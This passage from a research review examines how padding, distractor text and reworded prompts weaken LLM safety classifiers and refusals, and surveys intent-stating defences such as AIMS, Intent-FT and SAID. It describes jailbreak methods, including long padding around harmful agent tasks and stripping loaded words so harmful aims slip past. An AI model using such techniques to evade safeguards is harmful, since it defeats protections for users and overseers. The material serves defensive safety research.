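This is good evidence that attention to the passage causally affects the verdict, though the effect is small. An eightfold increase in attention more than reverses the average dilution but recovers only a fraction of what the classifiers had lost. The intervention changed 5% of the heads at a single token, so the rest of the loss may arise in other heads or at earlier tokens, or it may have another cause. Chen and colleagues describe their correlations as consistent with dilution rather than proof of it, and that seems right for the whole analysis.

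Evidence from other tasks supports the idea that dilution contributes to the decline. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) measured how widely a model spreads its attention. As the input grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the spread rose from 4.44 to 7.07 nats, equivalent to going from attention spread evenly over 85 tokens to attention spread evenly over almost 1,200. Concentrating the model's attention restored much of its lost ability to retrieve information. Chen and colleagues used the same idea for one of their two remedies. The other is to check a long input in pieces.

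### Why filler can be harmless when a model looks up a fact

Liu's experiments seem to contradict the results for safety classifiers. Five small models had to report a code from a long text that contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". When the rest of the text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, four of the five models gave the right code at least 96% of the time. One of the four, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stayed that accurate in texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

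That model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler consisted of sentences in the same form, some of which gave the river a different code. These conflicting sentences caused nearly all of the drop. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models were right at least 97% of the time when no sentence gave the river another code, and between 25% and 52% of the time when at least one did.

Over 126,473 trials, attention on the correct sentence explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in the models' loss, compared with 2% to 8% for length. Qwen2.5-1.5B did well until the sentence's share of attention fell to about 35%, then quickly got worse. A similar threshold could explain why Qwen3Guard-Gen lost only 8 points of recall up to 4,096 words but 46 points after that. Liu did not change the models' attention, so the results show that attention predicts loss but don't establish that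 it causes it.

Encyclopedia articles contain no rival code, so it isn't obvious why they hurt a safety classifier so much. The reason may be that the classifier has no exact wording to match. In Liu's task, the question repeats the wording of the sentence it is about, so attention heads can match the two exactly. A safety classifier has only general categories of harm, and a question about getting away with shoplifting may share no words with them. The gap in attention scores between the question and the filler would then be smaller, and less filler would be enough to outweigh the question.

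Another possible explanation is that harmless text counts as evidence that the whole input is safe. A paragraph about lighthouses contains no information about the river's code, but it is a typical example of what a classifier learns to label "safe". If each such paragraph shifts the classifier slightly towards that label, enough of them could outweigh one harmful passage, much as neutral pairs of beads pulled people's estimates towards the middle. Neither Liu nor Chen and colleagues tested these explanations.

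### Heads that let irrelevant text in

A few words of irrelevant text can weaken a model's answer even when the model doesn't have to search for anything. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, gave models the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" before it lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1, even though the added sentence names no other capital. Stating the answer beforehand raised the score by 4.8.

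The model still had its knowledge of Germany, since information associated with the word "Germany" was as strong with the irrelevant sentence as without it. The researchers then looked for attention heads that attended to the irrelevant sentence and contributed less to the score for "Berlin". They multiplied these two quantities, averaged the result over many examples and called the top-scoring heads intrusion heads.

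With the irrelevant sentence present, these heads moved some of their attention onto it and promoted words related to computers. The score for "Berlin" dropped mostly because the question contributed less to it, while the irrelevant sentence did almost nothing to lower it directly. This is close to underweighting, because the relevant information is still available but has less influence on the answer.

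Blocking about ten of these heads from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors, on average over four tasks with mathematical, general and medical questions. Blocking twenty heads, some of which also retrieve useful information, recovered only 31%. Replacing the model's internal state at the last token with the state from a run without distractors recovered 98%, but in most of the models this recovery occurred close to the final layer, where the copied state already contains most of the right answer.

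On the factual sentences, blocking made the right answer more likely in three of the five models, but not reliably in Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. It also requires choosing the heads for each model and marking which tokens are context. The main tests used general models with about 7 billion parameters and included no safety classifiers or harmful requests.

Intrusion heads also differ from the heads Chen and colleagues identified. Intrusion heads are mostly in the last third of the network, and they matter because they attend to the distractor rather than to the relevant passage. Their effect on the right answer stops growing at about 50 tokens of irrelevant text, whereas most of the classifiers kept losing recall for thousands of words. Intrusion might help explain why a single document changes some verdicts, but it can't explain why recall keeps falling as more filler is added.

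## Refusals when irrelevant text surrounds a request

Irrelevant text consistently made the safety classifiers, which only have to label an input, miss more harm. Its effect on refusals by chat models, which have to decide how to respond, is much less consistent. As irrelevant text accumulates, some chat models refuse harmful requests less often and others refuse them more often.

### Agents with padded tasks

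*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) studied agents, which are chat models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a search engine or a social media account. The researchers used AgentHarm, a benchmark of 44 harmful tasks, such as frauds and disinformation campaigns, each in four versions. Its tools are simulated, so nothing the agents did reached the real world. The researchers chose the easiest version, which spells out the steps and names the first tool to use, so that any failures would come from the padding rather than the task's difficulty.

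The padding ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and came before or after the task. It consisted of random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia and textbook passages related to the type of harm, or descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. Some of those other tasks were also harmful, so they aren't strictly distractor text. The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task.

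| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks, no padding | Refusals, longest padding | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | about 5% | about 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | about 80% | 10% to 40% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | mostly 10% to 20% | higher near its input limit | fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | very high | no lower | stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

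Grok 4 Fast has a range because the paper's abstract gives about 10% and its results section gives half of the original 80%.

A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean greater caution. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, although it kept getting worse at the tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the refusals. For example, a model that can't find its task among random tokens may reply that it can't help, and the language model that labelled the replies may have counted this as a refusal.

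GPT-5 caused the opposite problem, because the usual judge missed the safe alternatives it offered instead of refusing, so the researchers used a stronger judge with stricter instructions for that model. They accessed the models through commercial services, which may apply their own safety filters.

### Loss of safety and loss of ability

AgentHarm also scores how much of each task an agent completes. With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original value. Refusals explain part of this drop, because the share of tasks that the model did not refuse went from 95% to 60%, or 0.63 times the original share. Lost ability explains another part, since the model's score on harmless tasks halved. If refused tasks earn no credit and the model loses as much ability on harmful tasks as on harmless ones, its score should be multiplied by

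0.63 × 0.5 ≈ 0.32

which is close to the observed drop. The calculation is rough, because refusals of harmless tasks may already account for some of the halving.

The refusal rate alone overstates the danger of long padding for Grok 4 Fast. By 200,000 tokens the model could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so getting past its refusals would gain a user very little. Padding is more worrying where refusals have started to fall and the model can still do the work. For Grok, that range began after 5,000 tokens and ended between 50,000 and 100,000, when its ability collapsed. Within that range its score on harmful tasks stayed close to the level without padding, so the extra compliance had little effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a clearer case of padding increasing harm, because up to 50,000 tokens it refused slightly less and completed slightly more of the harmful tasks.

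In both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, padding before the task reduced ability more slowly than padding after it. Hadeliya and colleagues think this is because putting the padding first leaves the instructions closer to the point where the model starts to act on them. A safety test that only added padding after the task would therefore underestimate how much harm these agents can do when the task comes last.

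An agent can also refuse too late. Most refusals came straight after the task description, but a small share came after the agent had used at least one tool. Long padding increased that share, especially in Grok 4 Fast, and the researchers infer that padding may weaken early detection of harm. Another possibility is that the first step, often a search, looked acceptable by itself and the agent refused only when it had to post or send something. In either case, the agent may already have gathered information that helps the user.

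### Distractors that increased refusals

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant text can make some models better at refusing. They took harmful prompts from two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, and disguised them with two known jailbreak methods. They put either random documents or unrelated chat histories before each prompt. The table gives the average refusal rates in per cent.

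| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.3 | 75.9 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 37.6 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1 | 49.0 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.0 | 43.0 | 57.5 |

Lee and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose by 10.9 percentage points (28.6% in relative terms) with random documents and by 5 points (13.3%) with random chats. Even with the documents, the model complied with about half of the disguised prompts. GPT-OSS-120B refused less often with both kinds of distractor.

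The researchers also tested Gemini on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that can look alarming. Distractors lowered its refusals of these questions or barely changed them, so Gemini had not simply started to refuse everything. Its average score on eleven tests of reasoning, tool use and other skills fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 62.5 with random chats, so distractors had not made it more capable in general either.

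Lee and colleagues suggest that distractors amplify subtle signs of a jailbreak and so make it easier to detect. They did not test this, and there is another possible explanation. A disguise often works by getting the model to follow a story or an argument, and distractors may make the model less likely to follow it, just as they do with other instructions. The model would then refuse more often because the disguise had stopped working, even though it was no better at detecting disguises.

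Testing harmless requests in the same disguises would help separate the two explanations. If distractors make the signs of a jailbreak more noticeable, the model should refuse more of these requests too, but if distractors weaken the disguise, it should answer them because the underlying requests are harmless. The XSTest questions can't settle this because they aren't disguised. Testing undisguised harmful requests would also be useful, since neither explanation predicts that distractors will increase refusals when there is no disguise.

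The request's position may also have contributed. It came last, and Chen and colleagues' classifiers caught more harmful passages at the end of an input than in the middle.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that random text can make a model misaligned, but the evidence is weaker. They point to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, which fell from 94% to 60.5% when they added distractors generated to resemble the questions. Random documents lowered the score only to 90%, and random chats to 84%. The extra text may also confuse a model into choosing wrong answers without making it more biased.

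### Documents on the same subject as the request

People often ask about documents they supply, so the surrounding text is usually related to the request. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 1,543 such cases, with documents averaging 5,424 words. Crowd workers found documents on sensitive or harmful subjects and wrote instructions likely to draw an unsafe response. For example, they paired a study of fake news with a request to write a false message about share prices.

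The researchers tested sixteen models from 2024 or earlier, giving each instruction once before the document and once after it. They counted a case as safe only if both answers were safe. A set of language models judged whether answers were safe, and matched human labels on 92% of 500 test answers. The measure is broader than refusal, because a helpful answer that avoids the harm also counts as safe.

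All the models except the two from Anthropic scored below 55%, and every model did worse with the document than with the instruction alone. But a model had to answer safely twice with the document and only once without it, a stricter rule that could lower the score by itself. The last column of the table shows by how much. It squares the score for the instruction alone, which gives the expected score if the document had no effect and the two answers were independent.

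| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Safe, with document | Instruction-alone score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

Two answers to the same instruction are probably not independent, so the rule's real effect should be smaller than this. Still, the rule could explain most of the decline for Claude 3.5 Haiku and all of it for Mixtral. It can't explain the declines of about 60 points each for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

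Some instructions also complicate the comparison because they ask the model to rewrite or summarise the document, which it can't do without one. Padding reduced the models' ability to do harm in the AgentHarm tests, but here the added text may increase it. Any such increase is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline in safety, because average safety also fell from 79.9% to 46.3% on questions, which a model can answer without a document. That drop of about 34 points is between the drops for summarising (30) and rewriting (39).

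Lu and colleagues warn that a model's safety on short inputs doesn't necessarily predict its safety on long ones. This applies mainly to the eight open models, for which the correlation between scores on instructions alone and scores with documents is only 0.21. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, ranked second of the eight on instructions alone and seventh with documents. Across the eight closed models, the correlation is 0.93, so a developer could have used short tests to rank them fairly well, but not to estimate how safe they would be with a document.

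To test whether the subject of the text matters, the researchers gave four models 400 of the instructions with no context, random words, an unrelated document or the original related document. The three contexts were the same length. All four models were least safe with the related document, while random words and unrelated documents had similar effects. The difference was larger for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini than for the two Llama models.

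In Chen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, related filler reduced the classifiers' recall slightly less than random filler did. Unlike a classifier, a chat model has to write an answer, and related text may help it do so. Lu and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o mini refused an instruction given alone but complied when a related document was present, listing attack techniques that the document did not contain. They infer that the document activated related knowledge in the model. Like the article on shop security, a related document may also be real evidence of an innocent purpose, and so not pure distractor text.

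The effect of length also differed between models. For 200 of the instructions, Lu and colleagues varied how many of the document's most relevant paragraphs they included. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe over the first 500 words, then hardly changed as the text grew to more than 8,000 words. Because the first 500 words were the most relevant, the researchers think content matters more than length for the GPT models.

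### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that helps with a harmful request may have missed the harm, or recognised it and helped anyway. Lu and colleagues provide some evidence on this with two safety prompts, which they added to the same instructions and documents. The milder prompt reminds the model to behave responsibly, and the stronger one tells it to put safety ahead of helpfulness.

| Model | Safe, no reminder | Milder prompt | Stronger prompt |
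|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 87.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.1% | 76.3% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 45.6% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 60.2% | 84.4% |

Such large gains suggest that the models could still find the request and judge it correctly, but failed to act on that judgment. But a reminder may also make a model look for harm it would otherwise have missed. The benchmark contains only instructions likely to cause unsafe answers, so it can't measure how many harmless requests the models would refuse with the same prompts. Research from February 2026 found that models often infer a harmful aim in a long context and still don't refuse.

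Reading a model's internal states is a more direct way to check what it has recognised. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* turns the harm signal into a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's internal state is closer to its states for harmful instructions or for harmless ones. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, a version built on the chat model Qwen2 was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The harm signal also persisted in models trained to accept harmful instructions.

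The harm signal sits at the last token of the instruction, while refusal seems to depend on the fixed tokens after it, since removing them greatly reduced refusals of harmful instructions. The experiments did not include padding, but in most current language models, a token's internal state depends only on that token and earlier ones. Padding placed after a request therefore cannot change the harm signal at the request's last token.

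If this applies to Grok 4 Fast, the padding after its task could not have stopped it from initially registering the harm. Refusals must then have fallen either because information about the harm did not reach the end of the input, perhaps through attention dilution (underweighting), or because it did and the model still did not refuse (failure to act). Padding before a request, however, can change how the model represents the request itself.

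Researchers could tell these cases apart in an open model by measuring the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal at the end of the input. If padding before the request weakened the harm signal, that would point to a problem with recognition. A strong harm signal with a weak refusal signal would mean the problem arises after recognition.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the same separation in models' parameters. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and gave each parameter *W* the score

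*I*(*W*) = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*

where *L* is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer. Setting *W* to zero changes *L* by about −*I*, so removing a parameter with a strongly negative score makes the harmful answer less likely. The researchers set the parameters with the most negative scores to zero, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This affected at most 0.001% of the parameters, or about 80,000 of the 8 billion in Llama-3.1-8B.

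When the researchers removed the parameters behind generating harmful answers, such answers fell sharply, even under strong jailbreaks, but the models could still detect harmful requests, explain what was wrong with them and refuse. When they instead removed the parameters behind refusal, the models could still produce harmful answers. The parameters for generating, refusing, explaining and detecting harm overlapped very little.

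The altered models also refused many questions that only asked them to explain or detect harm. Orgad and colleagues had to bypass these refusals to see that the models could still do both. Further training on harmful examples restored much of the models' ability to produce harmful material, so they had not forgotten it.

Together, the two studies make it plausible that padding could weaken refusal while leaving recognition intact, though neither tested this. *HARC* addresses the separation between the harm and refusal directions with a training method that links them, both while the model reads the prompt and while it writes its response.

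### Training data that rewarded compliance

A few harmless words can undo a refusal if training has taught a model to respond to them. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, traces the source of one such failure in OLMo 2, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 first trained these models on examples of good answers, then on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. It released versions from before and after this second stage, called preference training, so outsiders can compare them.

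Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri took 120 prompts from real chatbot conversations, each of which combined a harmful request with a harmless instruction about the form of the answer. They sampled 100 replies to each prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model generally refused before preference training but complied much more often afterward. Without the harmless instruction, both versions refused. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model. Because the added instruction is so short, neither length nor dilution is a likely cause.

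To find the training examples responsible, the researchers collected prompts that the earlier version refused and the later one complied with. They averaged the model's internal states over each response and subtracted the average for the refusal from the average for the compliant answer. They did the same for each of the 378,000 training pairs, subtracting the rejected answer's average from the preferred answer's, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction of the first. In the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was harmful, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused. The researchers then changed the data and repeated the preference training.

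| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove answers from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

Retraining provides stronger evidence than the ranking alone because it shows that changing the data changes the behaviour. Removing the pairs did not lower scores on mathematics and instruction-following tests or increase refusals of harmless requests. Swapping the answers slightly lowered mathematics scores.

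Goodfire takes the success of swapping as a sign that many of the pairs were mislabelled. Whether they were depends partly on what a developer allows. The five highest-ranked pairs include sexual and crude comic stories and a poem that mocks a public figure's appearance, and some companies would let a model write at least some of these. But the model generalised from these pairs and also began to comply with requests to spread false information.

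The later version seems more likely to have failed to act on harm than to have failed to recognise it, since it still refused the same requests without the extra instruction. However, Xiao and Aranguri did not measure the harm signal, so the instruction may also have changed how harmful the request seemed to the model.

Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond one dataset. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that preference training on two other open datasets, Dolci and Tulu 3, improved general performance but made models less robust to some harmful requests. According to Ai2, these include requests for dangerous instructions inside a fictional story or hypothetical scenario, and Goodfire traced part of the problem in the Olmo models to its source.

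## Making a model state the intent before it judges

A model can refuse the right requests in a test without having learned to recognise harmful intent. Words such as "steal" and "bomb" are common in harmful training examples and rare in harmless ones, so a model that reacts only to the words judges most plain requests correctly. It fails when a harmful request avoids such words or a harmless one contains them. When Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, removed the loaded words from a common set of safety-test prompts but kept the harmful aims, the share of prompts that drew harmful answers rose from about 4% to 88%, averaged across ten models.

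Loaded words also make models refuse harmless requests. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that eight open models had refused and replaced one word in each with an innocuous synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. The researchers also added single words to 20 harmless prompts that the model Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The ten words the model reacted to most strongly raised refusals by 37 points more than neutral words did.

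In nearly all of those refusals, the model mistook the added word for part of what the user wanted. In a test with harmful prompts, the researchers added an unrelated word at the end and asked the model, in a separate chat, which word didn't belong. It reliably named the word for 267 of 321 prompts, but on those same prompts the word still raised refusals by 33 points. The model didn't separate the stray word from the request when it answered, even though it could often do so when asked. Several research teams have therefore tried making models state what the user wants before they judge it.

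### From a padded prompt to a verdict

In a hypothetical case, a user pastes in 3,000 words on the history of canals, with a 40-word request in the middle. The user asks for a letter to parents, signed as the head teacher, that gives new bank details for a school trip, and mentions that they don't work at the school and that the bank account is their own. The request is attempted fraud, and it makes up 1.3% of the input.

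| Stated intent | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pose as a head teacher so that parents pay for a school trip into the user's own account | Unsafe | The statement leaves out the canals and keeps the fraud |
| Write to parents with payment details for a school trip | Safe | The statement leaves out the false signature and the owner of the account |
| Learn about the history of canals | Safe | The statement describes the filler |
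| Pose as a head teacher so that parents pay for a school trip into the user's own account | Safe | The model states the fraud but doesn't act on it |

When this works, the model's statement of intent contains only the harmful aim. The hardest error to notice is probably a statement that describes the request as a harmless letter to parents, because it summarises most of the request accurately. The harm lies in two details, which a short summary may omit.

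A model that states the intent first must still find the request in the full input, and filler could cause an error at that step. If it writes the intent and the verdict in one response, the filler is also still in its input when it reaches the verdict. Passing only the stated intent to a second check removes the filler from that judgment, much as Kemmelmeier's participants had to discard irrelevant information before the dilution effect disappeared.

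### Classifiers trained on human-written intents

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) built AIMS, a dataset for training classifiers to write down the user's aim before they label the prompt. They started with WildGuardMix, a public collection of safety-training prompts, and kept those that three small classifiers together rated as between 35% and 65% likely to be harmful. WildGuardMix labels about 70% of these prompts as adversarial, meaning they try to get around a safeguard.

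Six students described each user's aim in one sentence and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to safe or harmful. The guidelines told the students to rely only on the prompt and to describe the user's goal rather than how the prompt disguised it. The team kept 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts, and the descriptions of intent were typically 11 words long.

Students who labelled the same prompt often disagreed about whether it was harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This is to be expected because the prompts were chosen for being borderline, but it limits how accurate any classifier can appear. The intents that students wrote had an average similarity of 0.62 to each other (identical sentences score 1). Intents written by Llama-3.1-8B had a similarity of only 0.50 to the students', so simply asking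 a model for the intent may not produce the one that people see.

The simplest form of training produced the largest gain. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained to output only the label had an F1 score for harmful prompts of 66.8 out of 100 on two validation sets. The same model scored 75.0 when trained to output the intent before the label.

The researchers next used preference training, in which the model learned to prefer the students' intents to its own wrong ones. The best run raised the average score on five test benchmarks from 79.2 to 81.2. But when they ran each of two versions ten times with different sets of wrong intents, the averages were 79.5 and 78.6, so most of the gain came from selecting a good run.

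Large models also wrote out reasoning for smaller ones to imitate, with no intent, an intent written by a model or an intent written by students. A version with an intent scored highest in 9 of 12 pairings of large and small models. This is weak evidence, because two of the three versions included an intent, so one of them would score highest in about 8 of 12 pairings by chance. In the best pairing, the average score was 80.0 with WildGuardMix's original labels, 81.1 with the students' labels and 82.2 with the students' labels and intents. The students' labels accounted for half of that 2.2-point improvement.

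The highest score came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers to each prompt and learns from a reward for each one. The reward was a product:

*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> × *R*<sub>label</sub> × *R*<sub>length</sub> × *R*<sub>intent</sub>

A wrong label makes the whole reward zero. If the label is right, a second model compares the stated intent with the student's and sets the last term to 1 for a good match, 0.5 for a decent one or 0.1 for a bad one. A correct label with a badly wrong intent gets at most a tenth of the full reward. The table compares this reward with a version that rewarded only the format and the label. The last column gives the best result from six existing safety classifiers.

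| Benchmark | Format and label reward | Full reward | Best existing classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 87.1 | 86.3 | 88.8 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 83.3 | 80.8 | 86.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.8 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 95.8 | 94.5 |
| ToxicChat | 68.5 | 74.3 | 73.3 |
| Average | 81.8 | 83.6 | 80.9 |

Rewarding accurate intents raised the average score by 1.8 points but lowered the score on two benchmarks. The gains were largest on XSTest, which includes alarming but harmless questions, and on ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations. Both versions had to state an intent, so the comparison measures the value of stating it accurately, not of stating one at all. The model that compared intents agreed with an expert about whether to reject an intent in only 74 of 100 sampled cases.

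Writing out the reasoning and the intent takes time. The reinforcement-trained classifier generated about 194 tokens per prompt in 25 milliseconds, while the simplest classifier that states an intent generated 18 tokens in 5 milliseconds.

The simplest classifier made both of the mistakes in the canal example. On WildGuardTest, 69% of its errors were harmful prompts that it labelled safe, and the intent it stated often repeated the cover story, such as a fictional or educational setting, but omitted the harmful content. On ToxicChat, it sometimes described a harmless aim correctly and flagged the prompt anyway. When one user asked, "Are you allowed to tell me instructions about illegal activities?", the simplest classifier and the reinforcement-trained one described the intent in almost the same words, but only the simplest one labelled the question harmful.

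At least one of three more heavily trained classifiers corrected between 66% and 73% of the simplest classifier's errors, depending on the dataset. The researchers looked only at prompts the simplest classifier got wrong, so these figures leave out any new errors.

Intent labels helped less with a much larger dataset. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) trained a classifier on 811,897 examples labelled by another model. Adding intent labels raised the average F1 score from 85.5 to 86.3 on prompts and from 84.7 to 84.8 on chatbot replies. Nearly all of the gain on prompts came from two of the ten benchmarks. The benefit may have been small because DT-Guard's intent label has only three values (normal, risky and attack), so it adds little to a label of safe or unsafe and carries less information than a sentence about the user's goal. Intents may also help most when training examples are scarce.

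### Chat models that state the intent before answering

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, applied the same idea to chat models with a method called Intent-FT. They took 100 disguised harmful requests, each paired with the plain request behind it. A larger model saw both versions, explained how to infer the plain request from the disguised one, and wrote a safe answer. The researchers added 500 ordinary instructions with stated intents and normal answers, then trained chat models on all 600 examples. (They used a higher proportion of ordinary instructions for GPT-4.1-mini.)

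The trained model states an intent before every answer, but it doesn't say whether the request is harmful. Yeo and colleagues left out that judgment because wrongly labeling a request harmful at that point would lead directly to a needless refusal.

The test used 100 harmful requests with several kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the success rate of whichever prompt-based jailbreak worked best. Intention Analysis is an earlier method that asks a model to analyse the intent first, without training it to do so.

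| Model | No defence | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98% | 60% | 40% |

A jailbreak counted as successful only if the answer received the maximum harm score of 10, so the method protects less than these rates suggest. In Qwen's worst case, 49% of answers scored 10, but the average score was 7.5. Intention Analysis often failed because the untrained model's stated intent missed the hidden harm. Llama's stated intents for the AIMS prompts may have missed it too.

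It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from stating the intent. The researchers also trained models on harmful requests with safe answers, which barely helped against the strongest jailbreaks. That training included neither intents nor disguised requests, so Intent-FT might work partly because its models had seen 100 disguises. A separate test gives better evidence that the intents themselves help. When the researchers gave models without Intent-FT training the intents that Intent-FT models had written, jailbreaks that had previously worked succeeded much less often against Llama and GPT-4.1-mini, though not against Qwen.

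Intent-FT had mixed but small effects on harmless requests. Llama lost 1.6 to 4.8 points on three tests of science and mathematics, Qwen did as well or slightly better, and GPT-4.1-mini changed by about a point at most. On 250 XSTest prompts, Intent-FT reduced needless refusals by Llama and GPT-4.1-mini, whereas ordinary safety training increased them substantially. When asked how to "smash" an exam, the trained model correctly inferred that the user wanted to do well.

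### Reducing a prompt to its aims

*SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no training. The chat model first summarises the user's core goal in a sentence, ignoring stories, examples and formatting. If the input is longer than 500 tokens, the system splits it and summarises each piece. The system then adds a short standard phrase before each goal and sends the result back to the model as a new request. If the model refuses any of these requests, the system refuses the whole original prompt. Otherwise, the model answers the original prompt as usual.

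The researchers tested SAID against six kinds of jailbreak. In the table, harm runs from 1 (safe) to 5, and quality is the average rating of answers to harmless requests, also out of 5. The last column compares the average generation time per token with and without SAID.

| Model | Harm, no defence | Harm, SAID | Quality, no defence | Quality, SAID | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4.34 | 1.05 | 3.84 | 3.76 | 1.32× |
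| Llama2-7B | 1.55 | 1.03 | 4.06 | 4.00 | 1.04× |
| Guanaco-13B | 4.16 | 1.27 | 3.66 | 3.39 | 1.24× |

SAID reduced harm scores almost to the minimum, and answer quality dropped little except in Guanaco. Intention Analysis was similarly safe on Llama2-7B, but answer quality fell to 2.41. However, all three models in the table date from 2023, and SAID detects refusals by their stock phrases. If a newer model gave a safe partial answer to a harmful goal, SAID would let the original prompt through.

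Extra wording could weaken even this short check. Phrases such as "Can I" worked well on Guanaco, but the model refused fewer harmful goals when the opening was wordier. The researchers suggest that the added words may dilute the harmful intent.

SAID also depends on the summary. If the summary reduces the fraudulent letter to a message about trip payments, the model has no reason to refuse. Splitting the input could put the request for the letter in one piece and the ownership of the account in the next, and each summary might then look harmless. But splitting did reduce harm on the jailbreak that spreads its aim across a long nested story, so summarising everything at once can also fail. The system also has to call the model again for each piece and each goal, so the amount of computation depends on the input's length.

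### Changing the intent but not the task

Stating the intent is useful only if the model then responds differently to different intents. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenSafeIntent* with 20 models not specially trained to state intents. They wrote 115 sets of prompts with GPT-5.4's help. Each set contains a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the prompts and graded the answers, and four people confirmed that nearly all the prompts had the right intent.

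A model passes a set only if it responds safely to all three versions, so two models with the same average safety can pass different numbers of sets. Suppose two models each give six unsafe answers to the 30 prompts in ten sets, making both safe 80% of the time. If one model's errors all fall in two sets and the other's fall in six, the first passes eight sets and the second passes four. In the actual results, GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.1-8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 passed more sets.

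The benchmark also scores how helpful safe answers are, from 0 to 1, and gives unsafe answers zero. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, at 0.56, and the mean for all the models was 0.42. A perfect score isn't realistic, because a model can often give little safe help with a malicious request. Models lost most of the avoidable points on ambiguous prompts, mainly by answering them unsafely.

The safety of a model's answers often varied with small changes in wording. Across the five versions of an ambiguous request, models gave only safe answers in 53% of cases, only unsafe answers in 21% and a mixture in 25%. Some of the mixed results may be due to chance, since most of the models choose their words partly at random and might answer the same prompt differently each time.

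Vague answers, which stayed on the risky subject but gave only general information, were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers to the request. When models turned the request into a safer task and helped with that, 19% of their answers were unsafe. The models were not assigned a type of response, so the prompts that received vague answers may have been riskier to begin with.

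Uppaal and colleagues then showed each model the ambiguous prompts it had answered unsafely, without its earlier answers, and asked what kind of response was appropriate. Some models mostly chose unrestricted help, which suggests they had not recognised the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it could recognise the risk but had failed to act on it. The question may have drawn attention to the risk, as safety reminders may have done in LongSafety. Still, a model like GPT-5.4 could state the intent correctly and then give an unsafe answer.

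### Short disguises and long filler

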